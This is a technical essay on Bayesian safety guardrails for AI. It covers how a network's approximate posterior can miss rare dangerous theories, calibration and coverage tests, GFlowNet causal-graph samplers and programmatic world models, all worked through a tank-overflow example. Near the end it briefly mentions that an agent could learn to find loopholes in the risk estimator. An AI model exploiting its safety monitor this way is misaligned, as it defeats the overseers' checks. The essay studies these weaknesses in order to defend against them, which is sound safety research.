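Their safety argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also does not cover misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so it puts the risk of a fast fill at 0.0057 even if the sensor is actually drifting. The 2024 bounds address this gap between the posterior and reality, but they assume the guardrail has the exact posterior.

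### Searching statements instead of theories

The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's average over all explanations instead of searching for a cautious theory, so a dangerous possibility raises the risk estimate only in proportion to its weight. Its threshold limits the relative increase in risk from answering. Suppose the operator makes a fast fill if the system answers and a slow one if it does not. Answering raises the predicted risk from 0.000038 to 0.0057, which multiplies the odds by about 151, so a strict threshold would block the answer. But the same rule could allow a large absolute increase where the risk is already high. For example, a threshold that lets the odds double would allow a rise from 0.20 to 0.33. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice.

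In his 2024 post, Bengio proposed searching for danger by sampling theories on the assumption that the action has caused harm. For a fast fill, this would produce the drifting-sensor theory in 53% of draws instead of 1%. Seven draws would then bring the chance of missing it below 1%, compared with 459 from the ordinary posterior. The theory drawn most often is also the one that Proposition 3.3 selects, because both depend on the product of posterior and harm. But the search relies on the network's own posterior, so it cannot find a theory that the network has left out.

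The 2026 system could run a similar search over statements. The Explainer would propose possible causes of an overflow, and the Predictor would estimate the probability and risk of each, such as a probability of 0.01 and a risk of 0.30 for "the level sensor drifts". Statements have an advantage over whole theories here, because the probability of the sensor statement stays at 0.01 however many drift rates it covers.

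But the 0.30 is an average over those drift rates. Suppose slow drift has a weight of 0.009 and an overflow chance of 0.25, while fast drift has a weight of 0.001 and a chance of 0.75. The average is still 0.30, so a search that stopped at "the level sensor drifts" would miss the worst case. Adding "and it drifts fast" would reveal the higher risk, but every added detail makes the statement less probable, so the search needs a stopping rule. The cautious-set bound does not provide one, because it applies to complete theories. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed bounds for partial explanations as an open problem, and compared these explanations to the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

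A cruder bound requires no search. The posterior predictive includes the true theory's contribution, $P(T^*\mid D)\,h_{T^*}$, so it cannot be smaller than that product. Combined with Proposition 4.2, this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h_{T^*}\le\frac{\text{posterior predictive}}{\delta\,P(T^*)}$$

With a prior of 0.1 and 96% confidence, the denominator is 0.004. The bound for a slow fill is $0.000038/0.004=0.0095$, just under the limit of 0.01, so a system that returns only probabilities could justify a slow fill. The bound for a fast fill is above 1, so it is useless. Dividing by 0.004 also multiplies any error in the network's answer by 250. If the network returned 0.000028 for a slow fill instead of 0.000038, the calculated bound would fall from 0.0095 to 0.0070.

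## Testing whether the network matches the true posterior

The 2024 bounds require the exact posterior, but a guardrail built on a network only approximates it. In his 2024 post, Bengio sorts the errors of such a network into three kinds. A missing mode is a theory that has substantial probability under the true posterior but almost none under the network's approximation. A spurious mode is a false theory that the network treats as plausible. In the third kind, the network has the right theories but gets their probabilities slightly wrong.

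The table below gives an example of each for a fast fill. The last column shows the highest risk in the cautious set at $\alpha=0.004$.

| Network | Posterior predictive | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.0057 | 0.30 |
| Missing mode: omits the drifting sensor | 0.0027 | 0.02 |
| Spurious mode: adds a bursting pipe, with a weight of 0.01 and a 0.50 chance of overflow | 0.0106 | 0.50 |
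| Inaccurate probability: gives the drifting sensor 0.008 instead of 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.30 |

Bengio considers missing modes the only really serious danger. The bursting pipe makes the guardrail too cautious, which wastes time but doesn't cause an overflow. He would reduce small errors in the probabilities with further training and use confidence intervals to allow for any that remain. But if the network omits the drifting sensor, a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 will accept a fast fill that may have a 0.30 chance of overflowing.

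Spurious modes are more harmful if they predict safety. Suppose the network gave half its weight to a false theory in which the tank never overflows. The posterior predictive probability of an overflow would fall by half, to about 0.0029. The cautious set would be less affected, because the drifting-sensor theory would still have a weight of 0.005 and so remain in the set.

### Why the network's own samples don't reveal a missing mode

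Suppose the network gives the drifting-sensor theory a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The predicted risk of a fast fill is then 0.0028, almost as low as if the theory were absent. An engineer who samples 300 theories from this network has a 97% chance of never seeing the drifting-sensor theory, compared with 5% for a correct sampler. Its absence would therefore be good evidence of a fault, but only an engineer who expected to see the theory would recognize this.

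Training has the same difficulty. It can correct the network for sampling a spurious theory, because comparing that theory with the data exposes the mistake, but a theory the network never samples produces no error to learn from. Bengio compares this to reinforcement learning, where a system must sometimes try actions other than those it currently rates highest. He proposes drawing some theories from a second, more exploratory generator.

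He would also have the network consider every theory in the scientific literature. A prior that favours short descriptions gives these theories an initial advantage, because a description can refer to an encyclopedia entry instead of stating the whole theory. If this worked, the network would miss only theories that people had missed too.

### Comparison with exact answers

On a small problem, an engineer can calculate the exact posterior by going through every theory and then compare it with the network's. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic for the tank, and a computer can easily do it for the 1,024 theories of the exploding bandit. Prior-fitted networks have done well on this kind of test. These are transformers trained on data sets simulated from a chosen prior, and they return the posterior predictive directly. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced them in *Transformers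 Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022) and found that they came very close to the exact answers for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose posterior has a known formula.

Success on small problems may not carry over to large ones. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, point out that exact answers are available only for the simplest models, which typically differ in structure from the models people want to use. A plant with ten components, each working or faulty, has 1,024 possible combinations of faults. A plant with 100 components has about $10^{30}$, and a network that was accurate on the small plant could omit many of these combinations.

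A popular alternative is to choose a theory to treat as true, simulate data from it and check whether the network recovers that theory. Talts and colleagues warn that a single run can mislead. Suppose the engineer simulates one fast fill with a drifting sensor. In 70% of such runs the tank does not overflow, and a correct network then lowers the probability of drift from 0.01 to 0.007. The correct network would seem to fail the test, while a faulty network that always put drift at 0.50 would seem to pass.

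### Simulation-based calibration

Talts and colleagues repeat the exercise many times, drawing a new true theory from the prior each time. To test the network's inferences about the sensor's drift rate, the engineer draws a rate from the prior and uses it to simulate the tank's records. The network then samples, say, nine drift rates given those records, and the engineer counts how many are below the true rate. This count, from 0 to 9, is the true rate's rank.

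If the network samples from the exact posterior, then, given the records, the true rate and the nine samples all come from the same distribution. The true rate is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so each rank should occur about 100 times in 1,000 runs. This test doesn't require calculating the exact posterior, because the simulation supplies the true rate.

The pattern of the ranks also helps identify the fault. Too many 0s and 9s mean the samples lie too close together, so the network is overconfident. Too many middle ranks mean the samples are too spread out. If the counts rise steadily from 0 to 9, the samples are too low on average, and if the counts fall steadily, the samples are too high.

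The test misses some faults. For example, a network that ignored the records and sampled from the prior would still produce even ranks, because the true rate also comes from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, report that earlier implementations could never detect this fault. They recommend also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. With such a network, the true theory's likelihood would rank too high too often, because the true theory usually fits the simulated records better than theories drawn from the prior.

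Rare theories are harder to test. Suppose one run in 100 starts with a fast-drifting sensor, and the network never samples fast drift. In 1,000 runs, about ten would have fast drift, and their true rates would exceed all nine samples. This would raise the expected count for rank 9 from 100 to about 109. But even with a perfect network, the count would vary by chance, falling between about 76 and 125 in 99% of tests. The engineer would need about 7,400 runs before the expected count reached the top of the 99% range for that many runs. If the theory were a hundred times rarer, it would take 74 million runs.

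### Coverage tests and overconfident networks

A coverage test measures how often the set of theories the network considers plausible contains the true one. For each simulated data set, the engineer finds the smallest set of theories to which the network assigns a total probability of, say, 95%. Over many runs, that set should contain the true theory at least 95% of the time.

A test at too low a level can fail to detect that a network omits a rare theory. Suppose the simulated records are too short to change the weights of the tank's three theories much. Even a perfect network's 95% set then contains only the two valve theories. A network that omitted the drifting sensor would still have the true theory in its set in 99% of runs, so it would pass. At a level of 99.9%, a perfect network's set would include all three theories and never miss the true one, whereas the faulty network's set would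 miss it about ten times in 1,000 runs. Detecting the omission of a theory with a weight of one in a million would require a still higher level and millions of simulated data sets, which is feasible only if both the simulator and the network are fast.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues ran coverage tests on methods for inferring a simulator's parameters from data, including two amortized ones. They used seven benchmarks, from a toy problem to gravitational waves, and the experiments took months of computation. They found that all the methods could produce overconfident posteriors.

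They argue that overconfidence is worse for science than excessive caution, because wrongly excluding a correct value can send research in the wrong direction. Common measures of accuracy don't capture this difference. In one of their examples, an overconfident approximation and a cautious one are equally easy to tell apart from the true posterior, so both get the same score. A guardrail's designer also has reason to prefer the cautious approximation, because it is less likely to exclude a correct value.

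Hermans and colleagues also note that a network can pass the coverage test, like the original calibration test, by always returning the prior. They add that coverage is an average over simulated data sets, so passing the test guarantees nothing about the posterior for any particular data set.

Later work has reduced the overconfidence. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) adds a training penalty, called balancing, that favours less confident approximations. In his experiments, the balanced methods were often close to calibrated or underconfident. He also reduced overconfidence with Bayesian neural networks, which use a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. This approach can work with few simulations, so it suits simulators that need a lot of computation. These results are encouraging for the average case, but a network can allow for a wide range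 of drift rates and still leave out a different kind of fault.

### Correcting the samples

If a network outputs whole theories and the engineer can calculate their likelihoods, the engineer can also correct its samples. Let $q(T)$ be the probability with which the network samples theory $T$. Each sample counts in proportion to

$$w(T)=\frac{P(T)\,P(D\mid T)}{q(T)}$$

Reweighting the network's samples corrects inaccurate probabilities. For example, a theory that the network samples half as often as it should counts double. Reweighting also gives spurious theories almost no weight, because the product of their prior and likelihood is small.

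It can also create false confidence. If the network gives the drifting sensor a probability of 0.0001, 97% of batches of 300 samples contain only the two valve theories. If the network has those two in the right proportion, every sample gets the same weight. Equal weights normally indicate a perfect match, yet the corrected risk of a fast fill is still 0.0027, when it should be 0.0057. In a batch with one drifting-sensor sample, that sample counts about 100 times as much as any other, and the corrected risk jumps to 0.078.

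### Planting a rare theory

An engineer who suspects that the network omits a particular theory can make that theory common in the simulations. Suppose half of the simulated tanks have a drifting sensor, instead of one in 100, and the rest have normal or sticking valves in the usual proportion. The network's odds of drift are still based on one in 100, so the engineer multiplies them by 99.

Suppose each run is one fast fill. In 1,000 runs, about 849 end without an overflow, and 350 of those tanks, or 41%, have a drifting sensor. After the adjustment, a correct network also gives 41%. The network that starts from 0.0001 gives 0.7%, or about six drifting sensors instead of 350. This difference makes the fault obvious, though it was almost undetectable in 1,000 ordinary runs.

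For a rare theory, this test is much more powerful than the others, but the engineer must know which theory to plant. Like the credence test for known models, it gives no direct evidence about a theory nobody has thought of.

### Checking the laws of probability

A network that returns only probabilities offers no theories to sample or reweight, but an engineer can still check its answers against each other. One requirement is that a prediction must equal the average of the predictions the network expects to make after the next observation. Before the first fast fill, the predicted risk of the second is 0.0057. An overflow on the first would raise it to 0.164, and a fill without one would lower it to 0.0048. The average is

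$$0.0057\times0.164+0.9943\times0.0048\approx0.0057$$

If the average had come to 0.010, simulating a fill would have changed the network's prediction without adding any information about the tank. The requirement that the average equal the original prediction is called the martingale property, and it applies when the order of the observations does not matter.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it to test language models. Many researchers had suggested that language models perform approximate Bayesian inference when they predict from examples in the prompt. Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of observations, had them generate more, and compared the generated series with those from a Bayesian reference model.

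Given 50 coin-like observations, most models were consistent with the property when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often was not. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100. In an experiment with bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did so in a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty shrank too slowly with more data in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations.

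Falck and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning is not Bayesian. They focused on short series because small errors build up over longer ones. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The same problem would affect a verifier that simulated a day of 24 fills by feeding each result back into the network.

These results are a reason not to use an ordinary language model as the predictor without testing it. They are weaker evidence about a network trained to approximate a posterior, which nobody had trained these models to do. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and the data were small and artificial. Prior-fitted networks show that transformers can come close to Bayesian answers on small problems, and Bengio's 2026 Predictor would also learn partly by removing inconsistencies between its own answers.

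However, a network can be consistent without including all the theories. A network that included only the two valve theories could satisfy every law of probability and still return 0.0027 for a fast fill.

### Would an ensemble do as well?

In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a critic argues that an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, would provide most of the benefit of Bayesian methods. If the prior simply reflects which functions neural networks tend to learn, a Bayesian posterior would contain much the same networks as a large ensemble, including those that rely on the same misleading patterns.

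A defender accepts that an ensemble and a Bayesian learner would behave similarly in the limit but doubts that a small ensemble helps much in practice. They suggest that a Bayesian learner might represent the posterior with far fewer resources, have a prior that people can read or change, and make it easier to condition on very improbable events. The critic agrees that readable predictors would be valuable but sees no need for Bayesian methods to get them. Neither can point to a concrete algorithm, so the dispute is largely about what future methods will achieve.

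The tank example suggests that the size of an ensemble matters. If each member adopted one theory, chosen with its exact posterior probability, an ensemble of five would have only a 5% chance of including the drifting-sensor theory. Ordinary training could do worse, since all five members might settle on the normal-valve theory.

An ensemble can also consist of networks that each approximate the whole posterior. Hermans and colleagues averaged the posteriors of such networks and found that, on average, the ensemble had higher coverage than a single network. But averaging may not restore a missing mode. If one network in five gives the drifting sensor its correct weight of 0.01 and the others give it 0.0001, the average is about 0.002, too low for the cautious set at $\alpha=0.004$. A guardrail could instead use the highest weight that any member gives each theory, though this would admit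 more spurious modes. Using the highest weight would help if the networks made different mistakes, but not if they were all trained on a simulator in which sensors never drift.

### Why some queries will stay hard

More training should reduce these errors, but any practical network has limits. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain variables depend on each other, is NP-hard. This worst-case result holds even if the estimated probability is allowed to be off by any fixed amount less than one half.

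Computing a probability can require solving a logic problem. Suppose a plant has 100 components that may be faulty and many alarms, each of which sounds for certain combinations of faults. Working out whether any combination of faults fits a given pattern of alarms is, in general, NP-complete, as is verifying a ReLU network. A network that answers in a single quick pass is therefore unlikely to be right every time.

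This result concerns the worst case, and many real plants have a structure that makes inference much easier. Bengio suggests that the network could keep sampling at run time on difficult questions, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible continuations before it moves. Extra time may make the answer more accurate, but the search still has to reach the theories to which the network gives too little probability.

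In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume without proof that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the queries people are likely to ask. More precisely, they assume that the share of those queries with a large error approaches zero as training continues. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

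Rare queries can account for much of the risk. A tank filled 24 times a day is filled 8,760 times a year, so a network that was badly wrong on only 0.1% of fills would be badly wrong about nine times a year. If those were the fills on which the sensor had drifted, and the guardrail allowed a fast fill each time, the plant could expect between two and three overflows a year.

The paper's definition of overconfidence can also exclude an error that matters. For a chosen level $\rho$, a low estimate counts as a failure if the network's probability is below $\rho/2$ while the true posterior probability is above $\rho$. If the network returns 0.0027 for a fast fill when the true posterior probability is 0.0057, the error does not count at $\rho=0.01$, because 0.0057 is below 0.01. It does count at $\rho=0.0055$. The guarantee eventually covers every level, but smaller levels may require more training.

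In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the network's estimates of risk. Because the agent chooses its own actions, errors that are rare on ordinary queries could become common on the queries it produces. A test based on ordinary queries would then give little evidence of how accurate the network is when the agent uses it.

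### When no theory is correct

Even an exact posterior can be wrong if the model cannot express the true theory, a problem called misspecification. In that case, if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. A theory's relative entropy from the truth is the average amount, per record, by which the log-probability under the true theory exceeds the log-probability under that theory.

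Suppose a leaking second pipe gives every fill, fast or slow, a 0.01 chance of an overflow, but the model contains only the original three theories. If the records contain only fast fills, the sticking valve is the closest theory, since it predicts 0.02 while the others predict 0.001 and 0.30. After about 630 fast fills, or 26 days, it would typically be 99 times as probable as the normal valve. The model would then overestimate the risk of a fast fill by a factor of two. For a slow fill, however, it would predict a risk of about 0.0001 instead of the true 0.01, so switching to slow fills for safety would not reduce the risk.

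Simulation-based calibration and coverage tests would not reveal this, because they draw the true theory from the same three theories. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the model's predictions with real data. The sticking-valve theory predicts about 20 overflows in 1,000 fast fills, but the plant would have recorded about ten. If the theory were true, a count that low would occur only about 1% of the time. The engineer would learn that something was wrong with the model, but not that the slow fills were the danger.

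Bengio and colleagues require at least one of the causal models the Predictor considers to be correct. They argue that this is plausible because the models can be programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific theory. But a correct program may be so long that the prior gives it almost no weight, and the network also has to find it. They accept that the posterior itself may be wrong if the prior is poor or the model is misspecified.

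Real observations with known answers can correct some of these errors, as they do in conformal methods. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) compares several methods that learn from such observations. With 1,000 observations on a simple Gaussian task, all of these methods produced nearly even ranks, while networks trained on simulations alone did not. On a wind-tunnel task, the ranks remained uneven for every method.

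## Neural networks that sample symbolic theories

Several of these tests need a network that outputs whole theories. In a hybrid design, the distribution over theories stays in the network's weights, but each sample is a causal graph, an equation or a program that people can read. One version uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to sample causal graphs, and researchers have compared it with exact posteriors. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio supervised, sets out the theory of GFlowNets.

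### Building a graph one arrow at a time

Suppose the plant records three facts about each fill: whether the valve ran hot (H), whether it stuck (S) and whether the tank overflowed (O). A causal graph joins these variables with arrows from causes to effects. It cannot contain a cycle, such as an arrow from H to S and another from S to H. Three variables allow 25 such graphs.

The GFlowNet starts with a graph that has no arrows. At each step, the network assigns a probability to stopping and to each arrow it could add, and the program samples one of these options using those probabilities. A mask rules out any arrow that is already present or would complete a cycle. The same graph can be built in several ways, because its arrows can be added in any order.

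Engineers can also use the mask to enforce what they already know. Suppose they rule out a direct arrow from H to O, and all arrows from O because the overflow comes last. Six graphs remain. Each graph's reward is its prior probability times the probability it gave the data. The rewards below are scaled to whole numbers.

| Graph | Reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 2 | 0.01 |
| H → S | 9 | 0.045 |
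| S → H | 9 | 0.045 |
| S → O | 18 | 0.09 |
| H → S → O | 81 | 0.405 |
| H ← S → O | 81 | 0.405 |

Each graph's posterior probability is its reward divided by the total reward, 200. Six rewards are easy to add up, but there are more than $10^{18}$ graphs for ten variables and about $10^{72}$ for twenty. The network therefore has to learn to sample graphs in the right proportions without calculating the total.

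### The balance condition

Let $G'$ be the graph $G$ with one more arrow. $P(G'\mid G)$ is the probability that the network adds this arrow, and $P(\text{stop}\mid G)$ the probability that it stops at $G$. The method also uses a fixed backward probability $P_B(G\mid G')$. If $G'$ has $k$ arrows, any of them could have come last, so $P_B$ can simply be $1/k$. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, train the network to satisfy

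$$R(G)\,P(G'\mid G)\,P(\text{stop}\mid G')=R(G')\,P_B(G\mid G')\,P(\text{stop}\mid G)$$

for every such pair, where $R$ is the reward. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. It is cheap to compute in common families of models, because a new arrow changes only the part of the reward that concerns the variable it points to.

The condition is easier to understand as a statement about flow. Define $F(G)=R(G)/P(\text{stop}\mid G)$. The condition then becomes

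$$F(G)\,P(G'\mid G)=F(G')\,P_B(G\mid G')$$

The flow can be pictured as water that enters at the empty graph and runs along the possible additions, with an amount $R(G)$ draining out at each graph $G$. $F(G)$ is the total amount that reaches $G$.

No arrow can be added to H → S → O, so the network must stop there and the flow equals the reward, 81. Half of it, 40.5, arrives through H → S and half through S → O. The same holds for H ← S → O, which receives 40.5 each through S → H and S → O. The graph S → O therefore carries its own reward of 18 plus 40.5 for each of the two larger graphs, for a total of 99. H → S and S → H carry $9+40.5=49.5$ each. The empty graph carries $2+49.5+49.5+99=200$.

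These flows determine what the network should do. At the empty graph, it should stop with probability $2/200=0.01$, add S → O with probability $99/200=0.495$, and add each of the other two arrows with probability 0.2475. The graph H → S → O then arises by two routes, with a total probability of

$$0.2475\times\frac{40.5}{49.5}+0.495\times\frac{40.5}{99}=0.2025+0.2025=0.405$$

which is its posterior probability.

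The same argument works for any number of variables. Let $u(G)$ be the probability that the network passes through $G$, and $F_0$ the flow at the empty graph, where $u=1=F_0/F_0$. Suppose $u(G)=F(G)/F_0$ for all graphs with $k$ arrows. For a graph $G'$ with $k+1$ arrows,

$$u(G')=\sum_G u(G)\,P(G'\mid G)=\sum_G\frac{F(G)\,P(G'\mid G)}{F_0}=\frac{F(G')}{F_0}\sum_G P_B(G\mid G')=\frac{F(G')}{F_0}$$

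because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The formula therefore holds for graphs of every size. The probability of stopping at $G$ is $u(G)\,P(\text{stop}\mid G)=R(G)/F_0$. Since the network always stops somewhere, these probabilities add up to 1, so $F_0$ must be the total reward and $R(G)/F_0$ the posterior.

This proof assumes zero loss on every pair of graphs, but with more than a few variables, training can visit only a tiny fraction of the pairs. Deleu and colleagues reuse stored steps from earlier graphs and add some arrows at random to encourage exploration. The sampler can still miss a mode if training never reaches that graph.

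### Early tests against exact posteriors

The 2022 paper tested the sampler on five variables, which allow 29,281 graphs. For each of 20 random linear models with Gaussian noise, the team simulated 100 observations and calculated the exact posterior by scoring every graph. The sampler's probabilities for individual arrows, and for longer causal paths, correlated strongly with the exact ones.

That version sampled only graphs. An arrow from S to O shows that sticking can affect overflows, but a verifier also needs to know by how much. In *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single Generative Flow Network* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023), the network first builds a graph and then draws its parameters, such as the strength of each effect. On 20 new data sets with five variables, its arrow probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 0.018 and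 a correlation of 0.998 with the exact probabilities. The best competing method had an error of 0.215 and a correlation of 0.819.

The drifting-sensor theory in the tank example has a weight of only 0.01, so a sampler could omit it and still have an average error of 0.018.

With more variables, the team could not score every graph. In 2022 the sampler was competitive with other methods on 20 variables and on 50, though its results on 50 varied more. Deleu and colleagues attribute this partly to the network not fitting the balance condition closely. On the largest problem in the 2023 paper, which had 61 genes, the sampler predicted new data better than two methods based on Markov chain Monte Carlo.

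Exact comparisons could go somewhat beyond five variables. Deleu describes a method that, for suitable models, can sample from the exact posterior without listing the graphs. The computation required grows like $2.829^d$ for $d$ variables, which is about a billion for 20 variables but more than $10^{22}$ for 50.

The sampler did worse on real data. The 2022 team used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells and compared the sampled arrows with a published graph. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the sampler scored 0.541, and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. The published graph may be incomplete, so these scores are only a rough guide. With 5,400 measurements, many from experiments that altered particular proteins, the sampler scored 0.700. Earlier researchers had reached 0.816 with the exact posterior, so much of the remaining error came from the approximation.

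More data can make training harder, because the posterior then concentrates on a few graphs and adding one arrow can change the reward by an enormous factor. When Deleu and colleagues trained the sampler on 4,200 protein measurements in 2023, it underestimated the probabilities of the theories it sampled. The fit was much closer with only 100 of the measurements.

### Larger graphs in 2025 and 2026

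Those experiments are three to four years old, but some GFlowNet research still uses graphs of similar size. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) compares three training algorithms on graphs with five to eight variables and finds that none is consistently best.

Amortized causal discovery has produced much larger graphs. The GFlowNets above must be retrained for each data set because the data determine the reward. Amortized methods, such as the one in *DAG-FM* (2026), avoid this by training one network on data simulated from many causal models. *DCD-PFN* (2026) splits the task by first predicting each variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

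Such a network also has to avoid cycles in the graphs it samples. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) samples an order for the variables and a set of arrows between them, then keeps only the arrows that point forward in that order.

*CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on graphs with up to 500 variables and applied it to graphs with up to 1,000. Its mean average precision, a measure of how well a method ranks true arrows above false ones, was 99.6% on data like its training data and 84.4% on other data. The lower figure is more relevant to a real plant, which may not resemble any of the simulations. The verifier depends on the probabilities the network gives to rival graphs, and neither figure establishes that these are right.

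A network can also reproduce a flawed method perfectly. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose weights are set in advance to carry out the steps of a known causal-discovery algorithm. On synthetic data and seven published network layouts, it returned the same graphs as the algorithm, including the wrong ones. The paper warns against confusing accurate execution with accurate causal recovery.

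In principle, the balance condition also works for equations and programs, since it needs only objects that a network can build in steps and a way to score them. Deleu also discusses molecules and decision trees. A network could build an equation one symbol at a time, with the same kind of reward. But an unfinished equation or program may make no predictions, so it has no likelihood, and changing one line of a program can alter all its predictions. The reward therefore guides construction less well than it does for graphs, which is one reason to have a language model write the programs instead.

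### Checking the theories one sample at a time

A verifier can use exact methods on each sampled theory that includes its probabilities. Suppose a sampler produces the tank's three original theories, and the plant requires the chance of an overflow during a day of 24 slow fills to be below 0.01. That chance is 0.00024 for the normal valve, 0.0024 for the sticking valve and 0.047 for the drifting sensor, so only the drifting-sensor theory fails the requirement.

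If the verifier draws 1,000 theories and 990 pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share that passes is 98.2% to 99.5%. If the ten failures all involve a drifting sensor, an engineer can see this by reading them and recalibrate the sensor.

If all 1,000 had passed, the verifier could report with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of the network's distribution passes. The overall risk under that distribution would then be at most $0.01+0.003=0.013$, since the passing theories contribute less than 0.01 and the rest at most 0.003. This bounds only the average risk over theories, so an operator who wants protection against the worst plausible theory still needs the maximum risk over the cautious set.

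The verifier can reuse a proof when the same theory is sampled more than once. The tank has only three distinct theories, so three calculations are enough for a thousand samples. If the theories have continuous parameters, such as drift rates, no two samples will be identical. The verifier could then prove the result once for a range of parameters, for example with an interval Markov model, and count every sample in that range as a pass.

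But the confidence interval covers only random error from sampling the network. If the network omits the drifting-sensor theory, every sample will pass. After 1,000 samples, the verifier will report that at least 99.7% of the distribution passes, and after a million it will report at least 99.9997%, although the correct figure under the true posterior is 99%.

### Variables missing from the vocabulary

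A sampler also cannot propose a cause that it has no variable for. No graph over H, S and O can include a drifting sensor, however well the network is trained. But the list of variables is short and readable, so an engineer can notice before training that the sensor is missing.

A missing variable can also distort the rest of the graph. Suppose a damaged cover makes the valve overheat and lets in dust that makes it stick. Heat and sticking then occur together although neither causes the other. If the cover is not a variable, the six graphs above can explain this association only with an arrow between H and S. More data would increase the posterior probability of these incorrect graphs. Deleu and colleagues left models with unobserved variables to future work.

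The ban on cycles causes a related problem for a controlled system, because the water level affects the controller's next command and the command affects the level. A graph without cycles can represent this only if it has separate variables for different times, such as the level now and the level a minute later. Deleu and colleagues mention this approach, called unrolling, as a way to handle feedback in biology. Unrolling multiplies the number of variables, though the sampler could limit the extra work by using the same arrows at each time step.

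### When the data cannot identify the cause

The graphs H → S → O and H ← S → O have the same reward partly because they imply the same independences. The only independence either graph implies is that once you know whether the valve stuck, its temperature doesn't help you predict whether the tank overflowed. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and passive observations alone cannot distinguish them. If the prior also treats them equally, their posterior probabilities stay equal. In that case, if one of the two is correct, years of records would rule out the other four graphs and leave these two with a probability of 0.5 each.

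The two graphs disagree only about the effects of actions. For example, installing the cooling fan would reduce sticking and overflows if H → S → O is correct, but not if H ← S → O is. Cooling the valve is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so removes the influence of that variable's usual causes. If the verifier checks whether cooling reduces overflows, about 40% of the sampled graphs pass now, and about 50% will pass after years of records.

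The sampler therefore has to keep both graphs. On the protein data, the 2022 GFlowNet sampled several equivalent graphs. A competing method, BCD Nets, returned only two different graphs in 1,000 samples, and they were not equivalent.

With further assumptions, passive data can identify a single graph. Deleu gives the example of linear effects with Gaussian noise of equal size in every variable. But anyone who relies on this must defend the assumption about the noise.

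Structure learning usually also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out. Deleu notes that this holds for almost all distributions. Controllers are a worrying exception, because engineers design them to cancel disturbances. If a controller closes the inlet just enough to offset every rise in pressure, the flow stays constant. The records then show no association between pressure and flow, and a sampler could wrongly omit the arrow between them.

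An experiment often settles the question better. Suppose the valve normally sticks on 10% of fills, and H → S → O predicts that the fan will reduce this to 1%, while the other graph predicts no change. After 50 fills with the fan on and no sticking, the first graph is $(0.99/0.90)^{50}\approx117$ times as probable as the second. The method in *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) can also use experiments in which nobody recorded which variable was changed, because it infers that variable along with the graph.

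Some experiments are too dangerous to run, such as deliberately miscalibrating the sensor on a tank of toxic liquid to see whether it overflows. If equivalent graphs predict different outcomes for such an action, the posterior stays split between them, and a cautious verifier has to require that the action be safe under all of them.

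## World models written as programs by language models

A language model that writes the world model as a program can draw on its training text to add variables, such as whether a drain is clogged, while a graph sampler can use only the variables someone gives it. The program is separate from the policy, formal if the programming language has defined semantics, and readable if it is short enough. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on games, where they know the true rules and can count the program's mistakes.

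### The tank as a program

In a simplified notation, the tank's table becomes a probabilistic program of eight lines:

```
def day(fills):
    theory = choose({"normal valve": 0.90,
                     "sticking valve": 0.09,
                     "drifting sensor": 0.01})
    risk = {"normal valve":    {"fast": 0.001, "slow": 0.00001},
            "sticking valve":  {"fast": 0.02,  "slow": 0.0001},
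            "drifting sensor": {"fast": 0.30,  "slow": 0.002}}
    return [flip(risk[theory][speed]) for speed in fills]
```

Here `choose` draws one theory with the given probabilities, and `flip(p)` produces an overflow with probability `p`. Given a list of 24 fast fills, the program simulates a day. A standard inference algorithm can also condition the program on records, without training a network. For example, one overflow on a fast fill raises the probability of a drifting sensor from 0.01 to 0.53.

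An auditor can see that the program has no drain and that the water level does not affect the risk, and can ask where the 0.30 came from. The position of the `choose` line also matters, but this is harder to notice. If the line were inside the loop over fills, the program would draw a new theory before every fill and calculate the risk for a day of fast fills as 0.128 instead of 0.066. Both versions give 0.0057 for a single fast fill, so testing one fill at a time would not reveal the difference.

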